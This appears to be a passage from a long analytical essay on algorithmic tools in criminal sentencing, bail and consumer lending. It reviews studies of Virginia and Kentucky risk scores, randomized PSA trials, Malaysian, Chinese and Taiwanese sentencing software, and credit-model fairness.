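Virginia's legislature set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to free prison beds for violent offenders. From July 2002, people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who would otherwise have faced jail or prison received a risk score. The state's sentencing commission set the cutoff so that the quarter with the lowest scores would be recommended for an alternative, such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

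Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose risk scores were just below the cutoff, and who were therefore recommended for an alternative to jail or prison, with people just above it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference in their sentences must come from the recommendation. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges therefore did take the recommendation into account, but fewer than half of all the people recommended for an alternative got one.

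Stevenson and Doleac estimated the reform's overall effect by comparing the change in sentences for eligible offenders with the change over the same years for offenders the reform did not cover. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, although low scorers served less time and high scorers served more. Reoffending should have fallen if judges had been better at choosing whom to lock up, but there was no robust evidence of a decline. Judges also seemed to rely on the scores less over time. The peer-reviewed version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) also found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

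Angwin and colleagues report that supporters of risk scores point to slower growth in Virginia's prison population, but the growth could have slowed for other reasons. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which low-risk offenders got markedly less jail time. This result is consistent with no overall change in jail time if high-risk offenders got more.

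Judges departed from the recommendations most clearly when sentencing young defendants. Adopting risk scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12 percent, relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53 percent. Judges' leniency spared many young defendants harsher sentences, but it also limited how much the tool could improve public safety, because judges released some of the people most likely to reoffend.

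Judges were also more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had changed racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores.

Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether prison had cancelled out the benefit by making high-risk people more likely to offend. They found instead that incarceration reduced reoffending over periods of up to seven years after sentencing, though this includes the time people spent locked up. A simpler explanation is that reoffending is hard to predict. Even the best model they could build explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who was reconvicted, although it could still sort many people into higher and lower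 risk groups.

The tool for sex offenders had the opposite of its intended effect. Sentences for rape fell on average after its adoption, even though it could only raise the recommended maximum and people who scored just above a cutoff got sentences 34 percent longer than those just below it. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have protected them from political criticism for leniency they already thought was right.

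Most Virginia felony cases end in guilty pleas, and prosecutors have the score during plea negotiations. Some of the response to scores attributed here to judges may therefore come from prosecutors.

### Kentucky, Dane County and Utah: what scores did to bail

Bail is a fairer test of a risk score than sentencing, because the purpose of a bail decision is closer to what the score predicts. A defendant awaiting trial has not been convicted, so the decision should not depend on what punishment they deserve.

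Stevenson and Doleac (2018) use Kentucky and Virginia as case studies of how much a tool's effects depend on the judges who use it. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examines Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased. Because the whole state changed at once, the effect of the scores is hard to separate from that of other changes in those years.

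Random assignment removes this difficulty. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A local formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues' first paper on the trial, explains that a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and that this numbering essentially randomized which ones reached the judge with a PSA. Assignment lasted 30 months, between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

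Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed interim data from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen the PSA and in about 76 percent when the judge had. Since most of this agreement would have occurred anyway, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that judges follow a tool. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, so the scores changed which defendants got cash bail more than how many did.

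It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements, because nobody knows what people held on cash bail would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to solve part of this problem. If each group has 1,000 similar defendants, about the same number in each would offend if released on a signature. If 160 released defendants offend in the group without scores and 150 in the group with them, the scores have led the judge to impose cash bail on about ten more people who would have offended. Counting the released defendants who did not offend gives the same kind of comparison for wrongly imposed bail.

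By this method, the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes for any of the three outcomes or any group by race or sex. When the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA usually recommended the harsher option. When given a PSA recommendation of cash bail, the judge still released almost half of the defendants on a signature. If the judge had always followed the PSA, the judge would have imposed cash bail on considerably more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

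The trial leaves open the possibility that risk scores can help. It covered a single county, the data were not final, and agreement rose by only 6 points, which left little room for outcomes to improve or worsen. The main calculation also treats a missed offender and a needless bail as equally bad, which many people would reject.

Utah's judges differed from the PSA in the other direction, by being stricter. They decided bail from paper files, with no hearing and no argument from either side. In the group without scores, they demanded cash bail from 80 percent of the defendants for whom the PSA recommended release. Seeing the recommendation reduced this to 72 percent, and overall releases rose from 18 to 24 percent of cases. The scores come from the same formula as in Wisconsin, but each place has its own habits and its own rule for turning scores into advice. Knowing that judges overrode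 the tool therefore isn't enough to tell whether they were more lenient or stricter than it advised.

The Utah judges may have had good reason for some of their severity. Among defendants in the group without scores whom the PSA recommended releasing, 14 percent of those given cash bail were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years, compared with 10 percent of those released. The judges may have noticed something in the police officer's statement that the PSA does not use. But cash bail itself could also have caused some of the difference, for example if it led people to lose their jobs.

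### Are judges' departures mistakes?

In a well-known simulation reported by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and other researchers (2018) trained a machine learning model on bail records. They estimated that following its predictions could cut crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42 percent without more crime. Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to jail low-risk people whose current charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next riskiest defendants.

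Stevenson and Doleac doubt that all of this is error. If judges are deliberately lenient with young defendants, a simulation that counts every release of a high-risk teenager as a mistake will predict gains that judges would not want. They expect the same leniency in bail decisions, even though bail is supposed to concern only risk.

Angelova and colleagues (2025) compared 62 judges and found that a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial. A court could therefore gain more from finding out which overrides improve on the algorithm's recommendations than from banning or encouraging all of them.

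Cases such as Zilly's happen, but none of these studies suggests that judges generally defer to risk scores. Judges often override the scores, and the measured effects on decisions are modest. A review of 22 observational studies found somewhat lower incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

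Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 American states whose courts used risk assessment at sentencing by 2019, and seven more where at least some counties did. Their updated list, in *Online Appendix* (2023), includes Alabama, Illinois and Oregon, as well as Colorado for sex offenders. COMPAS is still one of the best-known tools. The LSI-R, a 1990s revision of a Canadian questionnaire called the Level of Service Inventory, is among the most widely used in the world for sentencing and probation, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Imai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that dozens of jurisdictions give judges the PSA for release decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one advanced machine learning system in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

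Researchers usually test these tools with a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't (ties count half). Random guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a tool at 0.70 ranks the pair wrongly three times in ten. Reviews from 2021 and 2022, on which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still rely, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, and between 0.57 and 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people.

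These numbers are good enough for sorting large groups, but they are poor grounds for certainty about any one defendant. They also don't show whether the predicted rates match the actual ones, which is what a judge would most need to know. A tool can rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk, and very few validation studies check for this. Of 11 studies that compared the pretrial tools' predictions across racial groups, three found weaker predictions for defendants of color.

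Newer guidance is more general. In March 2026, a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organization, published a framework to help agencies decide whether and how to buy and use AI. The Council's *Critical Case Studies*, published that September, applies the framework to three hypothetical cases: software that drafts police reports, general-purpose AI for public defenders, and tools that classify prisoners. An official deciding whether COMPAS belongs in a presentence report can follow the framework's steps, but none of the worked examples is about sentencing.

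## Systems that recommend a sentence

A judge who receives a risk score must still decide the punishment. Some courts in Asia use software that recommends the punishment itself, such as ten months in prison. No later event can show whether ten months was right, so developers build and test these systems using past sentences given by judges.

### Malaysia: from two drug cases to a national trial

On 19 February 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, typed the details of two drug possession cases into a computer. SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Used Artificial Intelligence To Sentence 2 Drug Offenders* lists these details as occupation, marital status, age, earlier convictions and the weight of the drug. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* reports that a recommended sentence then appeared on the court's computers and on a huge screen.

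Sarawak Information Systems, a state government company, developed the software with the judiciary, using cases that courts in Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak decided between 2014 and 2019. At first it covered drug possession and rape, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* says that Sabah later used it for drug possession and Sarawak for rape and sexual assault. But members of the courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam in August 2021 that it was available only for drug possession (*Seeing Eye to AI*, 2021).

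Chandran (2022), in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, reports that courts in Kuala Lumpur began using such a tool in mid-2021 for 20 types of crime. This version shows a recommended sentencing range. According to the University of Oxford's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), the range still comes from past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, so a magistrate in the capital sees what courts on Borneo have done.

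The table shows four reported cases. Details of the first come from Gempak's *Malaysian Judiciary Makes History Using Artificial Intelligence To Sentence Two Cases*, and details of the others come from the University of Oxford.

| Case | Recommendation | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kota Kinabalu, 2020: 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months |
| Kota Kinabalu, 2020: 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months |
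| Kuala Lumpur, 2021: voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit |
| Sandakan, appeal decided in 2025: 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months |

In the two Kota Kinabalu cases, the man with 16 times as much of the drug got the shorter recommendation. Other details may explain this, but the courts told Mohd Nizam that the code was confidential. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to work from hints in the judgment to guess how the model might work. One of the methods they discuss is linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to past cases. An invented example is

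$$\text{months} = 8 + 2 \times \text{earlier conviction} + 5 \times \text{grams}.$$

A first offender with 0.16 grams would get 8.8 months, and someone with an earlier conviction and 0.01 grams would get about 10. A defence lawyer who had the real weights could check whether the tool had counted something unfairly, such as unemployment.

The company removed race from the model to reduce bias, but magistrates on the peninsula still enter the offender's nationality, occupation and marital status, any of which may be associated with race. Hu and colleagues' paired-case test showed that language models change sentences over irrelevant details, and they treated a defendant's occupation as irrelevant to most crimes.

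Judges don't have to follow the recommendations. Chandran cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, which found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the tool in a third of cases. Some judges gave shorter sentences because of mitigating circumstances, and others gave longer ones because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter people. The magistrate who raised ten months to twelve wanted to send "a clear message" to offenders. But earlier judges probably also considered deterrence when they set the sentences in the tool's data, so she may have counted it twice by adding two months. The High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why.

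A tool can influence a magistrate even when the magistrate departs from its recommendation. A magistrate who would have chosen 18 months might choose 12 after seeing a recommendation of 10. Agreement doesn't prove influence, because the magistrate might have given the same sentence without the tool.

Hamid Ismail, who defended both men in Kota Kinabalu, objected in court that the tool might affect the magistrate's thinking. The magistrate answered that it would only assist her decision. He later told Chandran that he considered the tool unconstitutional and that the criminal procedure code did not provide for it. David Wong, then the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, said he had expected a challenge and that nobody would know whether the tool was constitutional until a court tested it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

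Wong also said that defendants could change their plea after learning what sentence the software proposed. This gives them useful information, but a mistaken recommendation could persuade someone to plead guilty, even if the judge would have departed from it.

In the Sandakan case, a man argued on appeal that the ten-month sentence recommended by the tool was excessive. The High Court reviewed the magistrate's reasoning and upheld the sentence because he had applied the relevant principles and considered everything he should. The passage that the University of Oxford quotes does not discuss whether the software was reliable.

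As of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory AI training for judges. The government was consulting on a general AI bill, but its published plans did not mention criminal procedure. Malaysia was also reviewing its criminal justice system, and the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) gives this review as one reason to study the sentencing tools there.

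### How a model learns from Chinese judgments

In *Judges and Algorithms*, Ho (2025) lists China among the countries that already use sentencing systems. China also has millions of criminal judgments on which researchers can train models. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) write that Chinese judges already use software that predicts the charge and the relevant law, but that no existing method predicts the length of a sentence satisfactorily.

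Their own system uses a small language model, Qwen3-8B. It receives a description of the facts and lists the factors that matter for the sentence, such as the amount stolen or a confession. When it lacks information, it searches one of four collections: 51,784 statutes, about 1,200 legal books, 10.7 million past judgments and 200 local sentencing guidelines. It retrieves the three best matches, continues reasoning and then gives a specific sentence.

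In one test case, a man in Hunan province took a deposit of 50,000 yuan for timber he didn't own. National law sets a maximum of three years for fraud involving a "large" amount and a range of three to ten years for a "huge" one, but doesn't set the threshold between them. The model searched the Hunan guidelines and found that 50,000 yuan counts as huge there. The man had confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness, for which the guidelines allow a reduction of up to 40 percent. The model recommended three years, the same sentence the court gave. An older system that relied on statutes and past cases missed the local threshold and proposed one to two years.

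The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries each case several times and adjusts itself to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score is

$$R = 0.8\,O + 0.2\,P,$$

where $O$ is 1 if the predicted sentence falls in the same band as the real one and 0 if it doesn't. $P$, between 0 and 1, is a second language model's rating of how well the facts support the listed factors. An attempt with perfect factors and the wrong band scores only 0.2, while one with worthless factors and the right band scores 0.8. Training therefore rewards matching the judge's sentence much more than identifying good reasons for it.

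The ten bands start with up to six months, six to nine months, and nine to twelve months, and end with more than ten years. If the real sentence was eight months, predictions of ten months and ten years count as equally wrong. If it was 11 years, a prediction of 19 years counts as correct. Chen and colleagues report accuracy by band but no average error in months, so a judge can't tell from their results how far off a wrong prediction is likely to be.

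The model chose the right band in 46 percent of the test cases from its main dataset and 44 percent of those from a second one. A much simpler program that looks only at which words appear in the description reached 42 percent on the main dataset but only 33 percent on the second, so the model's advantage is clearer on the second.

The number of bands affects these figures. *Open the Black Box of AI* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted drink-driving sentences in Taiwan with 72 percent accuracy, but it covered only that offence and chose from only four bands.

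Real cases are probably harder to predict than those in Chen and colleagues' main dataset, which excludes cases with several charges and those that ended in a death sentence, life imprisonment or no prison term. The test therefore leaves out the decision between prison and probation, which is often the most important one for a defendant like the 23-year-old burglar. The description of the timber fraud also consists of what the court found at trial. A judge who writes up the facts after choosing a sentence may emphasize those that support it, which makes the sentence easier to predict than it would be for a tool used before sentencing.

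### Alerts about unusual sentences

Courts and prosecutors' offices in China also use such predictions for deviation alerts. In a simple version, a judge enters a planned sentence, and the software warns the judge if it falls outside the range predicted from similar cases. In a prosecutor's office, the same check can influence the sentence the prosecutor requests, before the judge sees the case.

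One advantage of an alert over a recommendation is that the judge has to form a view before seeing the prediction. An alert can also catch plain mistakes, such as typing 36 months instead of 3. But if court managers also see the alerts and count them, a judge with good reasons for an unusual sentence may choose a more ordinary one to avoid having to explain it.

A wide permitted range misses many inconsistencies, while a narrow one produces warnings about sentences that are merely strict or lenient. If the range were a single band, a model that puts more than half of its test cases in the wrong band would issue many false warnings. Tests on old judgments can't show how judges respond to warnings. Studying their response would require records of the sentence before and after each warning, and an outside check on whether the changes were justified.

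### Taiwan: a distribution of past sentences

Taiwan's system began as a way to search past sentences. In an early version, a judge selected facts about a drink-driving case and saw how many earlier cases matched and how their sentences were distributed. One search with three factors found 2,826 cases. A later version covers eight categories of offence, including sexual assault, and makes suggestions based on the selected factors.

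Taiwan's government also wanted to explain sentences to the public. *Answering "why only a light penalty?" for drink-driving*, by PDIS, a digital innovation team in the government, describes public complaints that courts were too lenient. Police figures showed an average of more than 50,000 drink-driving prosecutions a year. With so many cases, a court can find close matches for most defendants, which is much harder for an unusual kidnapping.

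A departure rate would mean little for a system that shows a distribution of past sentences, because the judge can choose any sentence within it. Errors by the software that labels the facts in old judgments can still mislead the judge. For example, if the software misses an injury in some driving cases, the longer sentences from those cases will appear among the ordinary ones and make an average sentence look lenient.

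The law professor Su Kai-ping (蘇凱平) argues in *人工智慧時代的司法韌性* ("Judicial resilience in the age of artificial intelligence", May 2026) that using AI in the second version raises constitutional problems, because it may conflict with due process, equality and the principle that punishment should fit the crime. He therefore thinks courts should be especially careful and treat it as a change to basic legal values, not as a technical upgrade. The dispute was still open when the article appeared.

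Taiwan's judicial branch also announced in 2023 that it would use generative AI to draft rulings in fraud, money laundering and unsafe driving cases. Bar and reform groups asked it to explain first how it would prevent errors and bias, according to the Taipei Times (2023). This was a separate project, but if a court used both kinds of software, one program could suggest the sentence and another write the reasons for it. A plausible explanation would then no longer be evidence that a judge had thought the case through.

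### What 6, 12 and 30 months tell a judge

The judge sentencing the 23-year-old burglar asks for comparable cases, and the software finds three, with sentences of 6, 12 and 30 months.

The three sentences add up to 48 months, so the mean is 16. None of the three burglars got 16 months, and the mean depends heavily on the longest sentence. If that sentence had been 60 months, the mean would be 26.

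The median, or middle value, is 12 months, and it would still be 12 if the longest sentence were 60. From the median, the judge can learn that one comparable burglar got less than 12 months and one got more, but not that the lower sentence was six months shorter and the higher one 18 months longer.

The sentences range from 6 to 30 months. A judge who sees this range knows that courts have disagreed widely, or that the cases were less similar than the software assumed. But the range doesn't show where most sentences lie, and a single extreme case can widen it.

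These figures don't explain the differences. The man who got 30 months may have threatened the owner with a knife, or he may have come before a strict judge. If he had a knife and the new defendant didn't, his case shouldn't be in the comparison. If he did the same thing as the others, the disparity is unfair, but the figures don't show which of the three sentences was right, and all three could be too harsh.

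Using the tool also changes the data. If the next three judges follow the median, the record will be 6, 12, 12, 12, 12 and 30 months. A later judge will see that four of six burglars got 12 months and may take this as strong agreement, although only one judge chose that sentence without the software.

### Consistency and its costs

The case for these systems starts with the inconsistent sentences that courts already give. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get similar sentences, whichever judge hears the case. Wong told SoyaCincau (2020) that people everywhere complain about inconsistency, asking "why is one sentence for a year while another is a fine only".

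Judges may sentence differently partly because they don't know what their colleagues do. Mohd Nizam discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao for software that predicts what a typical judge would consider proportionate. In his thought experiment, judges who see this prediction move closer to the average, but they can still depart from it in unusual cases if they give reasons. Defendants would also have a better idea of what to expect.

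This argument is strong where judges disagree for no good reason, but software can only compare cases using the facts it has. If the form has no field for a sick parent, a burglar who cares for one gets the same recommendation as a burglar who doesn't. In Sabah and Sarawak, the courts identified in advance the factors that lawyers most often raise in drug cases, and judges can depart from the recommendation because of other factors. This discretion helps only if someone notices the missing fact and the judge is willing to act on it.

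A model that follows past sentences can also repeat their mistakes. It will copy any bias against particular groups, as well as sentences that were too harsh for everybody, such as long prison terms for a tiny amount of a drug. Charles Hector Fernandez, a Malaysian human rights lawyer, told Chandran that sentences change with the times and public opinion. A model trained on cases from 2014 to 2019 will reflect such changes only if the courts keep adding new sentences to its training data, and those sentences will partly reflect the model's own recommendations.

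A recommended number can also leave out the reasons for a sentence. The judges who sentenced the three burglars may have wanted to deter others, reward a confession or protect a frightened victim. The average of their sentences doesn't show any of these purposes, so the next defendant has no reasons to challenge. The magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, by contrast, gave a reason for adding two months, which a higher court could accept or reject.

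Lawyers also worry that judges will defer to the software. Ismail told Chandran that "the AI acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its recommendation without question. The Khazanah Research Institute's figure suggests that most don't, and American judges often override risk scores too. But Chiao's requirement that magistrates give reasons only when they depart from the recommendation could make them defer more, since those with many cases would save time by agreeing. Requiring reasons for every sentence would remove that incentive.

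All three countries appear to lack an independent evaluation. The Khazanah Research Institute measured how often judges followed the recommendation, and Chen and colleagues measured how well a model matched old sentences. Neither study shows whether a court's sentences became more consistent or fairer once judges had such a tool. Courts could find out by showing judges the recommendation in a random half of cases, as courts in Wisconsin and Utah did with risk scores, and comparing how much sentences varied with and without it. Independent lawyers could then read a sample of the files, without knowing which judges had seen a recommendation, and assess whether the sentences fitted the facts. Their assessment is essential because consistent sentences can still be unfair, for example if a court gives every burglar 12 months regardless of the facts.

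## Lending models in use: what loan records show

Lenders keep records of what they charged and who repaid, so researchers can check how well a credit model worked on actual customers.

### From an application to a decision

When the bus driver applies for her $8,000 loan, the lender's software combines her answers with a report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts and payments. A model turns these facts into a probability of default. The traditional kind of model, logistic regression, gives each fact a weight, adds the weights up to get a number $z$, and converts it into a probability:

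$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}.$$

If the facts about an applicant add up to −2.2, her probability of default is 10 percent. If a missed payment adds 0.8, the total rises to −1.4 and the probability to about 20 percent. A credit score is usually this total on a different scale. Newer machine learning models combine many small decision trees, so a missed payment can count for less if the applicant has savings.

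Developers also have to define default. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the American nonprofit FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) mainly define it as falling at least 90 days behind, going bankrupt or having debt written off within a year. A borrower who is always two months late therefore doesn't count as defaulting. Because only about 2 percent of their borrowers defaulted, Zhao and Cochran gave defaults extra weight in training, as if one borrower in four had defaulted. This is common practice, but it makes a model's raw output far too high to use as a probability of default until developers rescale it.

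The decision then depends on money. Suppose the loan earns the lender $1,200 if the bus driver repays and loses $6,000 if she defaults. The expected profit is

$$(1-p)\times 1{,}200 - p\times 6{,}000 = 1{,}200 - 7{,}200\,p,$$

which is zero when $p$ is 1,200/7,200, or 16.7 percent. At a 10 percent risk the lender expects to make $480, and at 20 percent it expects to lose $240, so the missed payment turns an approval into a refusal. This is the cost formula from decision theory, with a wrongful refusal costing $1,200 and a missed default costing $6,000.

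The lender could also charge more. If the loan earned $1,800, the break-even point would rise to 23.1 percent and the applicant with a 20 percent risk would get an offer. But higher payments are harder to keep up, and borrowers with better prospects may go to a competitor.

### Whose losses count, and what price is fair

The formula includes only the lender's gains and losses. If a default also does $3,000 of harm to the bus driver, including that harm lowers the break-even point to 1,200/10,200, or 11.8 percent. If repaying the loan also saves her $2,000 in credit card interest, including both effects raises it to 3,200/12,200, or 26.2 percent. A regulator who cares about borrowers could therefore want lenders to be stricter or more lenient than they are, depending on which effect is larger.

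The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, marital status and several other traits, so lenders leave these out of their models. Credit scores also leave out income, partly because it is correlated with such traits, and lenders check it separately.

A lender might charge one of two applicants a higher interest rate, though both have a 10 percent risk of default, because its software predicts that she won't compare offers. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that American courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal loan terms between protected groups. If women compare offers less often than men, the lender's pricing could therefore be illegal even though its software doesn't use sex as an input.

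### Online and traditional mortgage lenders

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, looked for price differences that risk could not explain. They studied American mortgages insured by a government agency or guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies. Lenders bear little of the loss if these borrowers default, so they have little reason to charge one borrower more than another of equivalent risk.

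Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighborhoods with many minority residents. This cost them an estimated $450 million or more a year. On mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at traditional ones. It was smaller at online lenders for government-insured mortgages from 2009 to 2015, and for government-insured refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

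An earlier version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), also estimated that discrimination caused between 740,000 and 1.3 million rejections of minority applicants from 2009 to 2015, but found no discrimination in online lenders' approvals. Replacing loan officers with software may therefore do more for fairness in approvals than in prices. One possible explanation is that software removes the effect of a loan officer's prejudice, but lenders still use it to charge people what they will accept. These results describe lenders of the 2010s, whose software may be very different from today's.

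### Who gains when predictions improve

A more accurate model can help one group more than another. Suppose an old model assigns each of 100 applicants a 10 percent risk of default, and a better model assigns 70 of them a 4 percent risk and the other 30 a 24 percent risk. The 70 get cheaper loans, while the 30 are refused or charged more. If minority applicants are overrepresented among the 30, the improvement widens the gap between groups.

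Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared traditional and machine learning predictions of default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from machine learning. The researchers explain in a VoxEU summary that the unequal effects appear mainly in interest rates, while disadvantaged groups gain better access to mortgages.

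Both effects can occur together. If the old model gave 100 people a 20 percent risk of default, a lender that breaks even at 16.7 percent would refuse them all. If a new model finds that 40 of them have an 8 percent risk, the lender can lend to those 40. Among people who could already borrow, the same model raises the price of a loan for some and lowers it for others.

Zhao and Cochran studied 424,546 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a newer machine learning method that lenders widely use. They also tested whether adding cash-flow data helps, meaning the deposits, payments and balances in a person's bank accounts. The table shows the share of people whose predicted risk met the 3 percent limit they set for a cautious lender.

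| Model | AUC | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit bureau data | 0.865 | 65.2 percent |
| Logistic regression, bureau and cash-flow data | 0.868 | 65.7 percent |
| Machine learning, bureau data | 0.883 | 67.7 percent |
| Machine learning, bureau and cash-flow data | 0.885 | 68.2 percent |

Most of the improvement came from machine learning and little from the bank account data. The machine learning models also approved at least 9 percent fewer people who later defaulted. At the looser cutoffs that higher-cost lenders use, the models approved either a few more people or fewer people than before, but avoided even more defaults.

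Predictions improved for every racial and ethnic group. This doesn't contradict Fuster and colleagues, because every group can gain while some gain less. But there are reasons to expect smaller benefits in practice. The people in the data had better credit and higher incomes than typical borrowers, and lenders had approved all of them. Zhao and Cochran also tested the models on loans from the same 12 months as the training data, which makes a model look better than it would after a change in the economy. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, two large lenders, supported the study.

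### Thin files and noisy scores

About 69 million American consumers, or 27 percent, have either no credit file or a "thin" one with at most two accounts, according to estimates that Zhao and Cochran combine. A thin file can lead to a refusal even though it is not evidence that someone is a bad borrower.

In a simplified example, people who apply for a certain loan default 25 percent of the time on average, and two applicants' files both suggest a risk of 5 percent. If the first file is long, the lender might give it a weight of 80 percent and the average a weight of 20 percent, for an estimate of 9 percent. If the second is thin, the lender might give it a weight of only 30 percent, and the estimate is 19 percent. With a break-even point of 16.7 percent, only the first applicant gets the loan. (When the average applicant is a good risk, the same arithmetic can help a bad borrower with a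 thin file.)

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less accurate credit scores are for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They used credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. To include people whose mortgage applications had failed, they checked whether these people fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans, in the two years after applying. This avoids the problem of selective labels, although someone who neglects a credit card bill might still pay a mortgage.

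The AUC of a widely used score was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes than for those with higher incomes. For minority applicants, this means the score ranked a future defaulter and a reliable borrower in the wrong order in about five more of every 100 pairs.

One possible explanation for the accuracy gap is that a model built mostly on White borrowers fits other people badly. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training separate models for each group, and by giving minority applicants equal weight in a shared model. Neither change made much difference, even with machine learning. Differences in what the credit files contained explained about half of the gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely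 to have only one or two. Past defaults also made the score less informative.

The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often lack, did not help. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income applicants may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict.

In an economic model, equally precise scores would reduce the gaps in mortgage approval rates by about half. The model relies on assumptions about how risk and noise are distributed, so this estimate is less certain than the measured difference in accuracy. The finding about thin files probably still applies to newer models, because a better algorithm can't recover information that nobody recorded. Thin files can also stay thin, because people whom lenders refuse have no chance to build a record of repayment.

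Cash-flow data could help lenders assess people without a loan history by showing whether they pay the rent and keep money in reserve. Zhao and Cochran believe the benefits would be larger for people with little credit history than for their sample, but they had too few such people to show it. *Cash Flow Underwriting with Bank Transaction Data* (2025) applies the idea to small businesses in Malaysia, where new firms often lack a credit history, but its dataset has only 611 loan applicants.

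Lenders could also use language models in credit decisions to classify the short text that comes with each bank transaction. The mortgage assistants in *MortarBench* did similar work, and often listed deposits as possibly foreign because of the sender's name. A lender could have a language model sort deposits into wages and other income, then pass the totals to a conventional credit model. A mistake about a name would then affect the score even though the credit model never received the name. None of the loan-record studies described here covers a language model used as a mortgage assistant or to sort deposits.

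### Profit as a test of prices

Coots and colleagues studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. Software decided every approval and price without human involvement. The researchers had all the facts the platform used to estimate risk, which outsiders rarely get.

Researchers compared the annual return on loans to different groups. A lender that prices loans to match each borrower's risk should earn about the same return from every group. A higher return from one group suggests that its members are paying too much for their risk.

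| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3 to 8.8 percent |
| Black | 7.7 percent |
| Men | 8.3 percent |
| Women | 9.1 percent |

By this test, women paid too much relative to men, and Black borrowers got relatively cheap loans. The platform's aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans can't explain this pattern, because Black and male borrowers were among the riskier groups and should have produced higher returns. Differences in how people shop for loans did not seem to explain it either, since the researchers estimated that the gaps would have been similar if everyone had accepted the first offer.

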